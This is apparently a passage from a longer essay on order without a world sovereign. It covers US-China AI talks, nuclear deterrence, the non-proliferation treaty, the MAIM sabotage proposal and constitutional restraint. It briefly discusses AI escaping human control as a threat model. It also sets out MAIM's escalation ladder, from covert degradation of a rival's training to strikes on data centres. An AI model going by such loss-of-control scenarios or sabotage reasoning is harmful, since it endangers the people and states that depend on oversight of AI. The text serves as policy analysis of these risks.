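In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this result modest because neither side had made clear what form the talks would take. Officials met in Geneva the following May. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two presidents affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

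That was great-power management in Bull's sense. Two rivals recognised a danger that threatened them both and stated a limit on their own conduct, without a treaty or an outside body. The limit covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and left open how far AI might shape the warnings and advice on which a president would rely. The leaders provided no means of checking compliance, and satellite images cannot show who or what makes a decision in a command centre. Neither government had much reason to want a machine to launch its missiles anyway, so they gave up little by promising this.

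Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in May 2026, when they met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that those talks did not cover export controls on chips. Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

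The American and Chinese announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and the Chinese government refers to "AI". Both governments announced a further exchange for November. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

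A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel's ability to do what the inquiry of 1905 did depends on these details. An official who receives a warning at night has to know whether it is authentic and whom to wake.

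Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne also quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.

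This goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but the two phrases differ in meaning. Under the narrower one, a general could order an attack and leave AI to choose every target. Under the broader one, a person would have to take part in each decision, though perhaps only by approving an AI system's recommendation in a few seconds. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two presidents expected to meet again in December, at a summit in Miami.

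On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, who spoke of the three countries' "joint responsibility for maintaining international peace", as quoted in AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Bull's great powers justify their privileges by claiming this kind of responsibility. The three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, but they announced no arms control talks, and Putin acknowledged that their declaration was not binding. They also pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, one of which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes the analyst Jonathan Eyal as saying that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". Here management by the great powers worked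 against international law, although Bull hoped that the institutions would support one another.

### Whether a pretext constrains

Governments may break any of these understandings when it suits them and invent an excuse, but Bull argued that even an insincere excuse matters. A state that offers one admits that it owes others an explanation in terms they accept. Common rules "are not infinitely malleable", so some actions have no plausible excuse, and a government that wants to keep up appearances will avoid them.

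*Class on Hedley Bull* calls Bull's point about excuses deep, but it notes that he gives no examples and doubts that an acceptable excuse is so hard to find. The Suez crisis of 1956 offers some support for Bull. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt, then sent troops to the Suez Canal on the pretext of separating the two armies. When Egypt and Israel both accepted a ceasefire, the pretext disappeared, and Britain halted its advance a day after the first landings. But the pound was also falling, and the United States was refusing to help support it. That pressure would probably have stopped Britain even without the embarrassment of losing its pretext. In 2022, few governments believed Russia's claim that it was preventing a genocide in eastern Ukraine, and Russia invaded anyway.

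For AI, Bull's argument depends on how precise a rule is. A government that let software launch nuclear missiles could hardly claim to have kept the decision under human control. The Shenzhen understanding leaves far more room to claim compliance, because each side can decide for itself what counts as a "major" operation. Excuses also matter only when others know what a state has done. A state needs no excuse for a change to military software that it keeps secret, so Bull's argument has the least force where inspection is weakest.

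### The realist objection

Realists accept that states have common rules but attribute them to interest and power. The historian E. H. Carr argued that powerful countries persuade others to accept norms that serve the powerful. On this view, the United States and China promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons because both already wanted to, and the promise added nothing.

Cohen's notes make the disagreement testable by dividing Bull's position into two claims. The descriptive claim is that states recognise common rules and feel bound by them, and the explanatory claim is that this feeling is one of the causes of order. Most realists accept the descriptive claim, so treaties and speeches about the law are not evidence against the realists' view. A useful test needs cases in which the rules require one action and self-interest favours another.

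Cohen suggests looking for governments that tried to preserve a balance when they could have increased their own power, and for wars fought to protect another country's rights. One could also compare the stability of societies in which states must justify themselves to one another with that of systems in which they need not. Cohen rejects some of Bull's evidence, such as Nazi Germany's observance of ordinary diplomatic rules with its allies, because a country at war has plenty of selfish reasons to treat its allies properly.

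The historical cases above are hard to interpret because the states involved also had selfish reasons to act as they did. In 1814 Britain handed back most of the colonies it had taken from the Dutch, partly to strengthen the Netherlands against France. This served the balance of power, but a strong Netherlands also protected Britain. The coalition that freed Kuwait upheld a rule against conquest and also kept a large share of the world's oil out of Iraqi hands. Britain had a selfish reason to pay the *Alabama* award. None of this refutes Bull, who never thought that states act against their interests, but it does mean that history offers few clear tests of whether institutions restrain states.

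The new incident channel might provide a better test of whether states act from obligation or self-interest. Suppose Chinese officials reported a dangerous accident that American intelligence could not have discovered, and did so during a quarrel, expecting no favour in return. A sense of obligation would explain the report more easily than self-interest would, although a realist could still say the officials were investing in a reputation.

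The two views differ most in what they predict when interests change. If rules only reflect interest, a government will drop them as soon as it believes it is about to gain a decisive advantage. If Bull is right, habit, the need for an excuse and a sense of obligation may slow it down. That delay would be valuable if it gave other states time to respond, but even if Bull is right, it would not be reliable enough to answer the Leviathan argument.

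Bull warned against relying too heavily on international society. He considered it one element of world politics, in constant competition with the struggle for power and with loyalties and conflicts that cross borders, and thought it a mistake to interpret events as though it were dominant. Humphreys shows that Bull's main worry in the book was the decline of international society, which he thought had only a "precarious foothold". Among the causes he listed were ideological divisions and the spread of the system beyond its European origins. He also limited his judgements to the years up to 2000. In 2026 the United States and China both speak of "strategic stability", but they define it differently, according to the full title of CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

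### What these institutions can reach

The five institutions are best suited to conflict and racing between states, because they were made to restrain states. Diplomacy can stop an accident from turning into a war, and an understanding between the two leading powers could slow a race if each could verify the other's conduct. But the institutions' record has to be judged by their purpose, and Bull ranked the survival of the system of states, and the independence of its members, above peace. By that standard the defeat of Napoleon was a success, although the wars killed several million people. Russia, Prussia and Austria even used the balance of power to justify dividing Poland among themselves until nothing was left of it in 1795. A society that restores order by fighting can recover from its failures only if the weapons leave enough people and governments to make peace.

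Misuse of AI by individuals gives rival governments a common interest, because each wants to be the only body in its territory that can use force on a large scale. Even a pluralist international society could therefore agree that each state must stop its residents from building weapons of mass destruction, much as states agreed to treat pirates as everyone's enemies. But international institutions act on governments rather than individuals. They can press a careless government to watch its laboratories more closely, and a strong state can share intelligence with a weak one. Someone still has to find the few people who have a pathogen.

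Governments also share an interest in keeping control of AI systems, so testing methods and accident reports are good subjects for the talks between Washington and Beijing. After a serious loss of control, though, four of the institutions could not restrain the AI system. It would have no embassy, it would not need to justify itself to other states, and nothing would bind it to their rules. People would be in roughly the position of the Mongols' neighbours, facing a powerful actor with which they had contact but no shared rules or values. Of the institutions, only war would remain, and governments would have to stop competing long enough to fight it together.

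## Nuclear weapons without a world state

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations something close to a sovereign over a single technology. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mining to running reactors, and no great power could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy them first and would not surrender its veto, so the plan was never adopted.

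Many people expected a catastrophe to follow. The English novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. Yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. President John F. Kennedy worried in 1963 that as many as twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine countries have it now, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

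The non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 is the strongest historical evidence for order without a sovereign. These weapons can do harm on the scale that the Leviathan argument is about, and the states that hold them have had no common power over them. Whether this is a precedent for AI depends on why nobody has used the weapons again. Scholars usually credit some mixture of fear of retaliation, a moral taboo, the non-proliferation treaty, arms control and luck.

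### Deterrence through secure retaliation

In the 1950s most American nuclear weapons were bombs for aircraft that stood on a limited number of airfields. A Soviet strike that caught the aircraft on the ground might have left the United States with few weapons to retaliate with, so in a crisis each side would have had a reason to strike first. From 1960 the United States put missiles on submarines, which no enemy could reliably find, and the Soviet Union did the same. Once each side was sure it could retaliate, neither could gain by striking first. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. It resembles the self-enforcing agreements of repeated games, except that the threat of one round of punishment is enough to deter.

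The evidence for deterrence is that nuclear rivals with serious quarrels have stopped short of all-out war. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to fighting over Berlin and Cuba but drew back. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a river island in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, but neither conflict grew into a general war. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and SIPRI notes that both governments took steps to avoid escalation. Nuclear weapons did not prevent that fighting, though they may have helped end it.

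Fear of retaliation cannot explain restraint towards an enemy unable to retaliate. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, points out that for about ten years after 1945 the United States had first a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage, yet used no nuclear weapons. It also used none in Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, and Britain used none in the Falklands. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan rather than use them. Nuclear weapons also failed to deter China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq, which had none when they attacked the forces of nuclear powers.

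### The taboo on first use

Nina Tannenwald attributes these cases to a taboo, a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong and dangerous. She distinguishes this belief from mere non-use. In the 1950s few American officials expected the belief to take hold. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, then the country's most senior officer, predicting in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people "could lay their hands upon them".

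She traces the change to peace movements, the United Nations and states without the bomb, all of which pressed for restrictions while Washington resisted them. If she is right, the United States came to live under a norm it had tried to prevent, and the realists' claim that powerful states write the rules to suit themselves fails in the most important case.

The taboo works by putting nuclear weapons in a class of their own. A general who wants to use a small one has to justify crossing a line, even if its blast would be no greater than that of an ordinary air raid. But in Vietnam the United States dropped ordinary bombs equal in weight of explosive to dozens of Hiroshima bombs, and Tannenwald suggests that a taboo on one kind of weapon may divert criticism from others. Similarly, a taboo on AI that designs pathogens might make AI that breaks into power grids seem more acceptable.

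Ordinary Americans do not seem to share the taboo. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a survey experiment by Sagan and Valentino, asked people to imagine a war with Iran. Sixty per cent would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers (Stanford News, 2017). Answering a survey is easier than giving the order, and a president would also have to consider allies, generals and the precedent. But voters would apparently not stop a president who wanted to use the bomb, so the restraint has to come from officials and foreign governments.

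A sceptic can explain many of Tannenwald's cases without a taboo. The United States had few bombs in the early years, and later there were often no good targets, or officials feared that using a bomb would set a precedent for others. Tannenwald claims only that the pattern cannot be fully explained without the taboo, not that the taboo accounts for most of it. The taboo may soon face a harder test. The Pentagon plans to give tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes a larger role, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Pentagon officials argue that such options discourage rivals from using their own, but the options would also make it easier for a president to think of a nuclear strike as a proportionate response.

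### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, the other members receive access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to pursue disarmament. Members without weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors count it, seal it and watch it with cameras. The inspectors only need a good chance of noticing missing material while other governments still have time to react.

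Several countries abandoned plans for nuclear weapons or gave up weapons they had. South Africa built six bombs, took them apart and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. In 1992 inspectors' samples revealed that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it had declared.

That discovery did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Iraq did join, but it ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it showed to inspectors, who learned the programme's size only after Iraq lost the 1991 war. The agency then obtained wider rights to information and access, but only in countries that agree to them.

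Nobody can say exactly how many countries the Non-Proliferation Treaty held back, because some never wanted the bomb and others gave it up for different reasons. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, which protected both. American protection does not explain every case, since Sweden and Switzerland had no American guarantee and also did not build the bomb. Still, the treaty depends heavily on a few strong states that deny others the weapons they keep themselves. This is management by the great powers, and smaller members are subject to pressure that nobody can apply to the five recognised nuclear states.

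The bargain is under strain. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time running. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that members disagreed over Iran's nuclear programme, among other things, and that the conference's president called the failure "disastrous for this regime". *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that members still praise the treaty but do little to carry out their promises. The treaty remains one of the most widely adopted security treaties, as *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) points out. Members have so far shown their discontent by refusing to sign documents, and only North Korea has left to build a bomb.

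### Arms control after New START

The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Most of the reduction since then came as the Cold War ended, so the treaties that recorded it may have been as much a result of better relations as a cause. Arms control also limited missile defences. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits in 1972 so that each would stay vulnerable to the other's retaliation. Later treaties let each side inspect the other's missiles, which gave planners less reason to assume the worst.

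New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that American officials concluded Russia had not gone far above the limits, though it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during part of 2024. Russia therefore stayed close to a limit for about three years without inspections and with little goodwill. This is modest evidence that an agreement can hold after verification ends, at least when breaking it would bring no great advantage.

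New START ended on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the main limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In December negotiations had still not begun, though a dialogue had been promised at Shenzhen. If the United States and Russia loaded every missile and bomber to capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, although the Federation of American Scientists considers this highly unlikely. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It refuses to negotiate limits while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger.

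The decline of arms control has not yet led to nuclear war, which suggests that arms control was not the main reason for the peace. Such agreements also tend to break down when relations worsen. Russia suspended its participation in New START over American support for Ukraine, when the two countries most needed reliable information about each other.

### Near misses

The peace was partly luck. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. A member of the crew later said that the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow and thought war might have begun, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped calm him. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

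Computers and sensors have caused other scares. On 9 November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a test scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would not begin with five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. In January 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the case he could use to authorise a launch. Norway had announced the rocket in advance, but the message had not reached the operators.

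Optimists point out that in each case a person or a second instrument caught the mistake, and independent checks rarely all fail at once. But the checks are less independent in a crisis, because everyone already expects an attack. Three independent checks that each fail one time in ten let through one false alarm in a thousand. If each fails half the time, they let through one in eight. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very bad. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are still on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American, so a future officer in Petrov's position may have only minutes to recognize a false alarm.

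### What eighty-one years can prove

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the absence of war between the great powers "the long peace" in a 1986 article. He noted that nobody had designed the post-war order, yet it had already lasted about twice as long as the carefully negotiated settlement after the First World War. He thought nuclear weapons only partly explained the peace. Two great powers were easier to keep in balance than five, spy satellites made surprise attacks harder, and both sides followed unwritten rules, such as leaving each other's allies alone and never fighting each other directly. Some of those conditions have since disappeared, so the long peace is a weaker guide to the future.

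Statisticians and political scientists dispute whether the long peace shows a real change. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset modeled 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, assuming that the frequency of wars and the range of their sizes never changed. The simulated histories often included stretches as quiet as the years since 1945 and others as violent as the era of the world wars. The peace would need to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

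Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb reached a similar conclusion in 2016 after studying about two thousand years of conflicts. Wars that killed at least ten million people were more than a century apart on average. Even if such wars came at random about once a century, about half of them would be followed by a gap of at least seventy years, so a gap that long is unremarkable. They also argued that the average death toll in the historical record understates the true risk, because a few very large wars account for most of the deaths and the worst may not have happened yet.

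In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller compared the number of times states used force with the number of pairs of states that were in a position to fight. That rate did not fall after 1945. It was high during the Cold War and dropped only when the Cold War ended. He also did not find that wars had become less likely to grow once they began. He gave international orders some credit for reducing fighting among their members, but found that they can increase it between rival orders.

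The three showed that the record is too short to prove that the danger has fallen since 1913, but none showed that it has stayed the same. Clauset said that his result did not detract from the proposed explanations for the peace.

The chance of nuclear war can be estimated with a simpler calculation. Let p be the chance that some state uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year, and suppose p is the same every year. The chance of getting through the 81 years from 1946 to 2026 without such an attack is

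(1−p)⁸¹.

If the annual risk p is 1 per cent, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war is about 44 per cent, so the record would be hardly surprising. The highest annual risk consistent with the record at 95 per cent confidence is about 3.6 per cent, which comes from solving (1−p)⁸¹ = 0.05. At that risk, nuclear war would be about 84 per cent likely within the next fifty years. The true risk has surely changed from year to year, so the 3.6 per cent is a limit on its average.

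The record all but rules out a risk as high as Snow predicted. If the risk had been 10 per cent a year, the lowest his prediction implied, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would have been about 1 in 5,000. The record is weaker evidence for choosing between lower estimates. Someone who in 1945 thought that annual risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 were equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 32 per cent. The nuclear record supports the claim that states without a ruler can refrain from using terrible weapons for a long time, but it cannot show that they do so reliably enough to answer the Leviathan argument. Nor does it show that a single power would have done better, because there has never been a world state to compare.

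### Realists who wanted a world state

The realist Hans Morgenthau argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that permanent peace required a world state, but that one could not yet be founded because there was no world community to give it loyalty. By the 1960s he thought nuclear weapons had made the nation state obsolete. Hobbes's subjects obeyed their sovereign in return for protection, and no government could protect its people from a nuclear attack. John Herz, another realist, had argued in 1957 that bombers and missiles had broken the hard shell that once made a territorial state safe, though he later had second thoughts.

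This argument does not depend on how many years have passed without a war. If deterrence has a constant chance of failing each year, however small, a society that relies on it forever will eventually see it fail. But governments could reduce that chance with better warning systems, smaller arsenals and fewer weapons on alert. If the annual risk halved every twenty years, the risks over all future time would add up to a finite total, which could be quite small.

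The realist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer, because leaders who face certain ruin become careful. Scott Sagan replied that the military organisations that control these weapons make mistakes, cover them up and sometimes prefer attack. Daniel Deudney has argued that states could bind one another without founding a world state.

Morgenthau's objection to a world state still holds. The Baruch Plan failed because neither side trusted the other with the transition, and trying to impose such a plan could have caused the war it was supposed to prevent. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist during the First World War, wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The world avoided both the war and the world state, but by Morgenthau's reasoning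 it has only postponed disaster.

### From uranium to software

Nuclear restraint applied to the use of weapons. Between 1945 and the 1980s the two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, and no norm or treaty kept them from racing. They survived the race because stored warheads normally do no harm. If the danger of advanced AI comes from misuse alone, a similar norm against certain uses might be enough. If developers can lose control of a system while training or testing it, the race itself is dangerous, and the nuclear record gives little reassurance.

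The difficulty of getting fissile material is the main reason there are so few nuclear states. Inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and making it takes a reactor and a chemical plant that are hard to hide. Stolen model weights, unlike a stolen warhead, can be copied a million times. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material, since developers need them in huge numbers to train the strongest models and only a few firms can make them. But better methods steadily reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics and has changed little. A limit on chips can therefore only delay dangerous AI, and won't last as a limit on plutonium can.

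A nuclear test is also very hard to conceal. When North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, seismic stations around the world detected the explosion, although it was less than a tenth the size of Hiroshima's. Governments learned who had tested a bomb, and when. A developer can train a dangerous AI model without producing such an obvious signal, and may discover only later what the model can do. Hiroshima also helped to create the nuclear taboo, because everyone could see what the weapon did to a city. People may not agree on a taboo against a kind of AI until it has caused a comparable disaster.

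Deterrence requires knowing who attacked. Radar can show where a missile came from, and scientists can often identify the source of the material in a bomb from its debris. But an attacker who uses AI to break into a power grid can work through computers in other countries, and a pathogen does not show who released it. The victim may retaliate against the wrong government, and an attacker who expects this has less to fear.

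Secure retaliation survives better than the other conditions. A state that falls behind in AI but has nuclear submarines can still destroy a more advanced enemy's cities, so a lead in AI does not automatically become a decisive advantage. France, for example, could deter a would-be conqueror whose software was far better. This protection would end if AI helped the leader find the submarines or stop the missiles, and it covers only states that have nuclear weapons or a dependable nuclear ally.

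Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, and the strongest AI models still come from just a handful of companies in two countries. But these companies sell access to their models, which governments do not do with warheads. No terrorist has ever obtained a nuclear weapon, and this is due more to the scarcity of fissile material than to deterrence, so it is no reason to expect that actors who cannot be deterred will stay away from dangerous AI. Nuclear weapons also have no aims of their own, and the world has no experience of living with a weapon that might choose its own target.

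### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply deterrence to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power will tolerate a rival racing towards superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Threatened states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and because each state knows this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and claim that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

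The sabotage could escalate by steps:

1. Spies learn about the rival's project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training, so that the finished model performs poorly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think it is impractical to defend data centres against all these threats. Nobody can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They want governments to leave data centres vulnerable deliberately, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They also want governments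 to agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish ordinary commercial AI from a bid for dominance. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules.

MAIM is an argument for order without a sovereign. Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy" and reject an American project to win a monopoly, arguing that China would not wait quietly for it to succeed. They also doubt voluntary pauses, because "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". Hobbes made the same complaint about covenants without the sword, but under MAIM the rivals threaten each other with force instead of relying on a single sovereign.

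MAD and MAIM differ in timing, as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argued soon after the proposal appeared. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it can wait in a crisis because its submarines would survive a first strike. Under MAIM, it has to strike before the rival's AI is finished, based on a forecast. Waiting is dangerous, so each side has a reason to act early. In this respect, MAIM is more like the nuclear standoff of the 1950s, when bombers sat exposed on airfields, than the steadier balance that submarines made possible.

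Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, has focused on what rivals can see. A government watching the largest data centres may miss a better training method that needs fewer chips. It may also mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance. Suppose one in fifty large data centres is being used for such a bid, and intelligence agencies correctly identify 90 per cent of the dangerous sites and 90 per cent of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 sites, the agencies would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so about five in six flagged sites would be harmless. Inspections would improve these figures, so MAIM needs some of the cooperation it was supposed to make unnecessary.

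The threshold for action is also unclear. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, objected that the proposed danger sign, AI systems doing AI research on their own, is vague and may come too late for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence has never required perfectly clear lines. During the Cold War, neither side knew exactly what would provoke the other, and the uncertainty made both careful. That is a fair point, but American and Soviet leaders were sure they could recognise a nuclear attack once it had happened, whereas AI research looks much the same from outside whether or not a person is directing it.

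Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project too dangerous. With several rivals, the most suspicious one therefore decides whether the project can continue. This gives every capable government a veto over the others' projects, which could be useful against a reckless developer. It would also let a frightened or cynical government attack a competitor's data centres and claim to be acting out of caution.

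States have attacked one another's weapons programmes before, with mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded by putting more people and money into a secret weapons programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed Iranian centrifuges and delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and governments were still arguing about the programme at the review conference the following spring. None of these attacks set off a nuclear war, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The targets that matter most for MAIM are in the United States and China. Nobody has tried bombing either country's most valuable industry, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

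Sabotage would not directly stop a lone attacker with a stolen model. For that, Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips as governments track uranium, protecting model weights from theft and making AI systems refuse dangerous requests. There is a legal precedent for part of this, since the Security Council has required states since 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups. MAIM could reduce the danger of loss of control by delaying superintelligence, though Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. How long it can last depends partly on whether building the strongest AI continues to require enormous data centres, because a few ordinary buildings would not be obvious targets to bomb.

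## Law that binds rulers without a higher ruler

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI work. Rivals for power in a constitutional state also restrain one another without a higher ruler, but they do it through courts, budgets and fixed terms of office. If law can bind a government that commands the army and the police, there is an alternative to both anarchy and Leviathan, and many people already live under it.

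### Guns and gavels

In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over tapes that incriminated him. The Court had no soldiers, and the marshals who enforce federal court orders worked for Nixon's Justice Department. He gave up the tapes and resigned sixteen days after the ruling.

In *Law for States*, Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) argue that a state's obedience to its constitution should puzzle lawyers as much as its obedience to treaties does. Ordinary law governs a state's residents, and the state's police and prisons enforce it. Constitutional law and international law both govern the state itself, and no higher power enforces either. Hobbes thought legal limits on a sovereign were impossible for this reason. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin classed constitutional and international law as "positive morality" rather than law in the strict sense. Later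 lawyers kept these doubts about international law but mostly dropped them about constitutions.

The comparison could mean that treaties can bind as well as constitutions do, or that constitutions bind less than people suppose. Goldsmith and Levinson give some support to the second reading. The Supreme Court has seldom opposed a settled national majority for long, and when it resisted the New Deal in the 1930s, the backlash nearly destroyed it. Many constitutional rules, they write, "lock doors that powerful political actors do not much care about opening". Yet popular presidents leave after two terms, and populous states accept having the same number of senators as tiny ones, so the rules do sometimes restrain people who would gain by breaking them.

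The law's restraint on rulers has weakened recently in the United States. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports an Associated Press review of the second Trump administration's first fifteen months. Judges found the administration violating their orders in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had blocked its actions. It eventually backed down in about a third of the 31, and higher courts sided with it in nearly half. Legal scholars could recall at most a few violations in the whole term of any other recent president. According to Truthout, a *Washington Post* analysis found that no judge whose orders the administration had ignored had tried to compel obedience with punitive orders, perhaps because the marshals might refuse to carry them out.

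A country can survive this rate of disobedience for some time, because the losers can appeal, campaign and win the next election, but a ban on catastrophically dangerous AI could not survive it.

### What holds a ruler to the rules

James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, dismissed written rights as "parchment barriers" that majorities would violate whenever they wanted to. He put more trust in giving officials selfish reasons to resist one another. For example, the president commands the army, but only Congress can pay for it, and in theory members of Congress will protect that power because they enjoy having it. Goldsmith and Levinson note that not all of Madison's mechanisms worked as he hoped.

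A party in government may also leave its opponents free to criticise it, and may support independent courts, because it expects to be in opposition one day and to need the same protections. This is the logic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it fails for a party that expects never to lose power again.

The political scientist Barry Weingast has explained how a constitution can help people resist a government together. Suppose a government can take property worth 3 from either of two groups. Resisting costs each group 1 and works only if both resist. The group under attack will not resist unless it expects help. The other group loses nothing today, so it will help only if it thinks it has more than a one in three chance of being the next victim. Even then, each group has to believe that the other sees the attack in the same way. A constitution sets limits in advance, and a court can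 tell everyone at once that the government has violated them. Courts can therefore do much to restrain a government without commanding soldiers. A treaty on AI might similarly help states act together when each is uneasy about a rival's project but unwilling to act alone.

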